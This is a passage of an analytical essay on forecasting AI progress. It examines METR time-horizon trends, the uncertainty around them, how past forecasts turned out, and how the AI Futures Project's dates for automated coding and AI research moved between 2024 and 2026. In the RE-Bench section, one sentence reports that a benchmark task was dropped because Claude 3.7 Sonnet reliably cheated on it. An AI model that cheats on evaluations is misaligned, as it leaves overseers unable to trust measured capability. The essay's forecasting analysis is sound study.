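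Drawing tasks before runs matters because repeated runs at the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's runs at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Counting every run as separate evidence would make the intervals too narrow.

The models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, so a draw with many easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon. This raises the trend line without changing its slope much. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

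The intervals leave out several other sources of error:

- **Human times.** METR treats each task's length as exact, although Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the lengths are experts' estimates. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in human times widens the intervals for horizons by 14%.
- **The success curve.** METR assumes a particular relationship between task length and success. With a more flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for some older models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.
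- **The kind of task.** A bootstrap can only redraw tasks that METR already has, so it can't test whether the trend holds for messier work.
- **The future.** The trend may change.

Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty about dates to the last two. They also tested how varying the tasks, runs, models, human times and statistical settings changed the forecast date of a one-month horizon. The overall 80% interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. Fitting only models from 2024 and 2025 put half the probability between late 2026 and the end of 2027, but that fit used only seven frontier models.

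Comparing METR's two task suites is a weak check on the intervals. The newer estimate of 131 days lies within the older suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval covers how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 came from the older suite. Estimates from such similar suites should agree more closely than the interval's width implies.

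### Crossing dates from resampled models

The intervals for METR's doubling times come from resampling the tasks while keeping the models the same. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) resampled the models instead in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper on whether coding agents will lead companies to build software they now buy. To extend METR's trend to several thresholds, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. They then refitted the line to 10,000 resampled sets of models and recorded when each line crossed each threshold.

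| Threshold | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 167 hours at 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| 2,000 hours at 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

For the second row, 90% of the lines fitted to models since 2023 crossed between April 2027 and February 2028. That range spans ten months, while starting the fit in 2019 instead delays the date by 14 months. As with METR's own figures, the choice of fitting period matters more than the width of the interval.

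Malo and colleagues note that their ranges leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. Their data end with models released in April 2026. They describe the dates as extrapolations of a benchmark trend, not forecasts of when companies will replace the software they buy.

They also tested the trend on past data by fitting it to frontier models released before February 2025 and predicting the later ones. All eight later models had longer horizons than predicted, with a median of 3.6 times the prediction. That is 1.8 doublings, or eight months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Resampling estimates errors like this poorly because it only redraws models from before the cut-off, so it can't show a later change in the trend.

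A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, can already be compared with the first row of the table. It came out in September 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues measured its horizon at about one work week. The model therefore came out about three months before the date from the recent trend and 14 months before the date from the longer one. The comparison is rough because METR used newer tasks.

### Mixing exponential and superexponential growth

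A forecaster who is unsure of the curve's shape can treat each shape as a separate case. For each date, the forecaster estimates the chance of having crossed the threshold in each case and takes a weighted average:

chance by date t = w × chance if exponential + (1 − w) × chance if superexponential

Here w is the probability that growth is exponential. As an example, take a threshold of 20,000 hours and a first doubling of 131 days. Steady doubling from 16 hours takes 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is 28 months. Suppose that within each case the date has a standard deviation of 7 months. With equal weights, the average wait is 36 months, and

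variance = 7² + 8² = 113

Each case's date is 8 months from the average of the two. Combining that distance with the 7-month margin gives a standard deviation of 10.6 months, so a forecaster who averaged the two dates and kept the 7-month margin would be overconfident.

The weights have to come mostly from judgment, since Moss found that differently shaped curves fit METR's data almost equally well. In this example, raising the probability of superexponential growth from Hilton's 5% to Lifland's 45% would make the average date about six months earlier.

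If the threshold is an infinite horizon, the exponential case never reaches it. A forecaster who gives that case more than half the weight therefore has no median date and can only state the probability of reaching the threshold by a given year.

### When several units agree

A forecaster might also average the dates from several units, hoping that their errors cancel out. If k units each give a date with standard deviation s, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

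standard deviation of the average = s × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If three units gave independent forecast dates, each with a standard deviation of 12 months, their average would have a standard deviation of 6.9 months. With a correlation of 0.8 between the dates, the standard deviation would be 11.2 months, only slightly lower than with one unit.

The correlation is probably high between time horizons and composite indices. Both rank largely the same models and rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, which companies can also train on. Index thresholds are also often converted from hours. The AI Futures Project's model also links horizon, uplift and revenue, because Lifland and colleagues run all three through the same simulation. A randomised trial of uplift would add evidence that is more independent, because it uses different tasks and measures people's working time instead of AI's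 success rate.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In January, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra later calculated what different trends would have implied from that starting point.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
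|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's 80th percentile was below what either of the faster trends implied, so the forecast gave less than a 20% chance that growth would continue at its pace since 2024.

Five weeks later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made the forecast look too low. Cotra then guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is well short of that, so the revised forecast may be too high.

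A well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome at or above the 80th percentile a fifth of the time, so one such outcome isn't a bad miss by itself. But Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 were also low. The median for the top ECI score was 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. The median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, and the first two alone had reached $100 billion by July. For 2025, by contrast, Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey, so always predicting faster progress would have made those forecasts worse.

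Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of actual progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

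| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

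Not every forecast was too slow. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours for the 80% time horizon seemed on track in October, and the revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. The misses on AI's capabilities probably share a cause, the speed-up that began in 2024, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

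Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older one. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was a similar compromise. Treating the two trends as separate cases would have given fast progress a higher probability. If Cotra had put half the weight on the trend since 2019 and half on the trend since 2024, with a similar margin of error around each, 43 hours would have been at about the 75th percentile of the forecast instead of above the 80th.

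## How published forecast dates moved from 2024 to 2026

Forecasters who revise a date usually change several inputs at once, so the medians alone don't show why the date changed. The table lists the main forecasts with the unit, curve, threshold and milestone behind each. The last row comes from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whom Patel (2026) interviewed together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The AI Futures Project dates are the forecasters' overall medians, which can differ from what their models produced.

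| Forecast | Month | Unit | Curve | Threshold | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Effective compute | Steady growth in OOMs | 5 OOMs above GPT-4 | AI does an AI researcher's work | 2027 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | 80% time horizon; benchmark score plus gaps | Exponential or superexponential | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Superhuman coder | 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) |
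| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | 80% time horizon | Superexponential | About 125 years (Lifland), 3 years (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 (Lifland), late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| Kwa | February 2026 | Effective compute | S-shaped share of tasks | 99% of tasks | AI R&D automated | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | 80% time horizon | Superexponential | 1 year (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (Lifland), mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
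| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Uplift, revenue and time horizon | Uplift minus one roughly exponential | 20x uplift (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | January 2030 (Lifland), January 2029 (Halstead), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Research taste, uplift and others | Several | Taste of the best human researchers | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Overall judgement | – | – | Full automation | 2040 |

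Aschenbrenner and Kwa used the same unit and similar growth rates (1.25 and 1.1 OOMs a year), but their dates are about five years apart, almost entirely because they set different thresholds. In January 2026, Aschenbrenner's threshold was 2.5 OOMs away, and the middle of Kwa's range was 6.3 OOMs away.

### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Erdil's 2040 forecast is for "full automation", which sounds much broader than automating AI research, so it isn't directly comparable with the project's dates. It is more useful to compare forecasters' estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel reports that Erdil puts this at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

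The two differ mainly over how likely a software-only singularity is. Erdil means one strong enough to compress perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence, and gives such a singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

A difference of some 30 percentage points in one probability can easily move the median by a decade. Suppose a forecaster splits the future into a fast case, which ends before 2029, and a slow case. If the fast case gets 55%, the median falls inside it. If it gets 20%, the median is the date by which 37.5% of the slow case's probability has accumulated (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5), which could be in the late 2030s. Erdil still expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

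### April 2025: two methods for one milestone

The five rows after Aschenbrenner's, not counting Kwa's, come from the AI Futures Project, where largely the same people have changed capability units several times. Lifland and Jurkovic began with two methods for forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive.

The first, horizon extension, extends METR's trend until it reaches a threshold. Lifland's threshold was 80 times higher than Jurkovic's, but both got a median of 2027 because many of their simulations were superexponential and all of them included AI help with research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take the best people six months. He raised this 20-fold, to ten years, to allow for the difference between real work and METR's tasks.

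METR's own researchers had avoided superexponential curves. In the discussion under *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of them explained that a superexponential forecast would depend heavily on prior beliefs, such as whether growth speeds up by 10% or 20% per doubling. They felt this was too speculative for an academic paper. Their simple extrapolations to month-long tasks gave 2027 and 2029–2030, which already roughly covered their uncertainty.

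The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, the machine-learning engineering benchmark. It drops two of the seven tasks, one because models could pass it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. People typically scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI system at the time scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, a score that beats about 95% of human attempts. A logistic curve with a ceiling near 2 put that score in 2026.

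An AI that saturates RE-Bench still isn't a superhuman coder, so the forecasters arranged the abilities it would lack into a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the last. They then estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives the median estimates in months.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
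|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

If AI had saturated RE-Bench in mid-2026, Lifland's 42.5 months would have ended at the start of 2030. His published median from this method was earlier, 2028, because the simulation again included AI speeding up research. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

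The unit here is months of progress at the 2024 pace, so the forecaster doesn't have to convert anything into a date at the end. However, most of the entries are guesses. Lifland's 80% interval for the first row runs from 2 to 144 months. The method also depends partly on horizon extension, because that first row, his largest, is itself a time-horizon forecast. FutureSearch's later date comes mainly from the rows with little data to constrain the estimates, especially work without tests or detailed instructions.

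All the forecasters then set their overall medians later than their models' dates, at 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The group kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

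Within weeks, Lifland revised both methods in response to feedback. The May 2025 revisions moved his median from 2027 to 2029 for one method and from 2028 to 2030 for the other. The units and the milestone stayed the same, so the two-year shift came entirely from changes to the model.

### December 2025: three to five years later

The *AI Futures Model* kept the time horizon as its capability unit but changed nearly everything else. To compare the old and new models, the AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's median settings and the same milestone, the superhuman coder. The old model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, while the new one gave December 2031. The project also broke down the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031.

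| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can automate coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

New capability measurements account for little of this. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's settings predicted, and that added 0.6 years.

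The largest item has two parts. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The project hadn't noticed this assumption. In the new model, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a constant speed-up boosts growth only temporarily. The old model also overstated the uplift from AI on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of that excess came from the interpolation error that titotal's critique helped to expose, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of method.

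The headline milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the less demanding Automated Coder (AC). With Lifland's settings, the model's date for the AC was late 2030, about a year before its date for the superhuman coder. Comparing the old and new headline dates therefore understates how far the project's views had moved.

Lifland moved the model's forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April and was glad he had. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept its median and widened the range on both sides.

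Kokotajlo was already unhappy with the unit. He wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend "if only we had the data", and he gave some weight to revenue. The project's simple revenue extrapolation had the leading AI companies growing 4.1x a year from about $20 billion in annual revenue and reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. He said he would move his forecast earlier if horizons kept growing at the current pace or faster, or if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, but he thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two.

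### April 2026: a year and a half earlier

The slowdown didn't come, and in April Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, while Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The unit, the milestone and the type of curve stayed the same. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the 80% horizon required for an AC from three years to one.

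The project didn't say how much each change contributed. This rough reconstruction assumes an 80% horizon of one hour in January 2026 and doublings that each take 8% less time than the last, in line with the model's median setting. The geometric series used for the *AI 2027* curve then gives these waits.

| | 3-year threshold | 1-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 5.5 months | 45 months | 41 months |
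| First doubling takes 4 months | 32 months | 30 months |

The top left cell gives a date of autumn 2029 and the bottom right cell gives mid-2028, close to the published medians. The shorter doubling time accounts for 11 or 12 of the 15 months between them, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower threshold accounts for about three. Lowering the threshold matters less here than it would if the doubling time were constant, because it removes the last doublings, which are the shortest.

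Lifland's revision supports the same conclusion. The project lists no new threshold for him, only a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 5.5, but his median moved about as much as Kokotajlo's.

Part of the drop in doubling time came from a change in measurement. METR had switched to Time Horizon 1.1, whose tasks shortened the measured doubling time for recent models by about a fifth. That would reduce it from 5.5 months to 4.4 without any new models. The project also added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and re-examined the older data. Those two steps would account for the remaining drop of 0.4 months.

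Other evidence had less influence. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. AI company researchers whom the project respected were also repeating forecasts earlier than its own.

### August 2026: new units, nearly the same dates

The August update changed the capability units more than any other update, but it moved the dates least. It added uplift and revenue to the time horizon as ways to estimate when the AC will arrive, and each forecaster chose how to weight the three. Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. All three units gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, so switching between them can't explain much of his shift. One month of the shift came from comparing progress with the *AI 2027* scenario.

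This update also made the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this had been unclear before. The supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. The change makes the date earlier for any forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown, even without new evidence about AI.

Medians hide most of the disagreement within the group.

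| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10th percentiles are five months apart and the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Most of the late tail comes from adjustments made outside the model. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. These seemed too confident to Halstead, who cut them to 60% and 80%. Halstead worried, among other things, that the uplift trend might slow once AI's judgement and trustworthiness, rather than its technical skill, limit how much work people hand over.

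Other changes affected only what happens after the AC. The model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast progress less likely. But Lifland also now assumes that research taste improves a little faster, based on early results from the benchmark later published as *TasteVal*.

### Grading the scenario

The project has one more way of getting a date, and it doesn't need a threshold. It compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario and assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same relative pace:

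date = April 2025 + months in the scenario / pace

In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
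| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. But they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. When they included that slowdown in the *AI Futures Model*, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence moved later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August, more data had raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and how the project averaged them.

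The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping the February predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Individual grades varied widely. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The same time-horizon data produced two grades. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the graph the project had circulated by mistake.

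The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI does in the real world. The project's own grade for uplift was 17%. Using 17% as the pace in the formula would delay the automation of coding until 2035. That date isn't credible as a forecast, because much of the shortfall comes from the project lowering its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. But the objection is fair, since uplift is closer to research automation than anything else on the list. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, another real-world measure, had since exceeded the prediction.

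### November 2026: six routes to 2027

Less than three months after the August update, Lifland and colleagues moved to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and an earlier date. They all now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo's dates were the earliest, and he gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for the AC, an easier milestone, was January 2030, so his forecast moved more than two years earlier.

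They name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason. They derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from it, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later than events did. By that measure, events are moving at about 125% of the scenario's pace, having taken 19 months to reach a point that takes 24 in the scenario. In August, the average over many metrics had been around 75%.

The update dates the SAR in six ways.

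| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent rate of progress, as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Growth in the uplift that each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
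| Filtered *AI Futures Model* | Simulations that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date. The team ran simulations with the same model and parameter ranges, then discarded those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match 1.7x. The median SAR date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. This is earlier than the July and September dates partly because AI keeps speeding up research in these simulations, whereas the straight-line method holds the current pace fixed. The other reason is that in the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, a higher starting point than the straight-line method usually assumes.

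The forecast dates became later when the team required simulations to match an estimated AI speed-up of 1.2x for May 2026 as well. This ruled out the simulations in which the speed-up grew fastest. If the speed-up minus one rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 3.3 months. If it rose from 0.1 instead, it doubled every 2.1 months. Both paths reach 1.7x in November, but the faster one reaches a SAR sooner.

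The two dates for uplift per ECI point also depend on how much AI was helping a year ago. If it gave no meaningful help then, all of the acceleration happened within 12 months, so the trend is steep and the date is July. If the staff's own reports are accurate, AI was already giving some help, so the trend is flatter and the date is December.

Labour uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028, partly because its curve is exponential. The team thinks this may be too slow, since an exponential ignores the effect of automation on progress. But people may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make mid-2028 too early. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if a software-only singularity happens, which Erdil doubts.

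The filtered result is the hardest to interpret. Fewer than 4% of the simulations in Kokotajlo's version of the model reached a speed-up as large as 1.7x, and those are the ones with the most extreme settings. They are the best guide to what comes next if the model is basically right, but if it missed 1.7x because of a flaw in its structure, they match the data for the wrong reasons. The team looked for the mistake, trying new parameters and changes to the model, but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

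The six methods are not independent evidence, because they draw heavily on what is happening at one company, and several depend on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration there is due to AI. New data was therefore by far the largest cause of the November revision. The new units matter mainly because the old model, used alone, had given such a low probability to this happening so soon.

The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Like the SAR forecast, this assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The team advocates a pause or a slower pace of development. If that happens, the milestones will arrive later than forecast, but the delay won't show that the forecast was wrong.

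### Other forecasters on 2027

Anthropic had been predicting something similar for much longer. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In autumn 2025 Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He argued mainly from the time-horizon trend, which implied that AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% success by the end of 2026. He thought the horizon would be half as long on real engineering tasks inside a company.

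Greenblatt worked out the milestones that Anthropic's prediction implied, so that it could be tested early. If the prediction were true, agents would usually succeed at two-week engineering tasks inside the company by June 2026, and at tasks lasting many months by September. Engineers would be working almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September.

Measured by time horizon in hours, progress is far behind the schedule for Anthropic's prediction. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, or 20 when halved for internal work, which is a quarter of what the schedule required in June. The 20-hour figure is also two and a half times what Greenblatt's trend implied for the end of the year, so that trend was too slow. Progress measured by uplift appeared to be ahead of schedule in April, when Anthropic's staff reported a 4x speed-up. Greenblatt thinks that figure is much too high,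 but someone who trusted it could have concluded in spring 2026 that Anthropic's prediction was on schedule.

Greenblatt had also said that most ways of fully automating AI R&D before 2028 now involved a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The November forecasts rest on the claim that the trend has broken, more because AI is helping with research than because of any one discovery.

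Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters reacted too strongly to one report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so people who moved their dates in November were mostly making a change they should have made earlier.

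Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with their implications. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but one of Tadepalli's objections is that he thinks compute for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR's 80%, and the 1.7x that the filtered model has to match is too high.

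His other objection is to the step from a SAR to TED-AI. In the *AI Futures Model*, TED-AI is one more milestone in AI research, so any evidence of faster research moves its forecast date earlier. People who expect a long wait usually disagree, arguing that AI would still need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it takes time however good the researchers are. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so these people could accept every number in its report and still have no reason to change their date for TED-AI.
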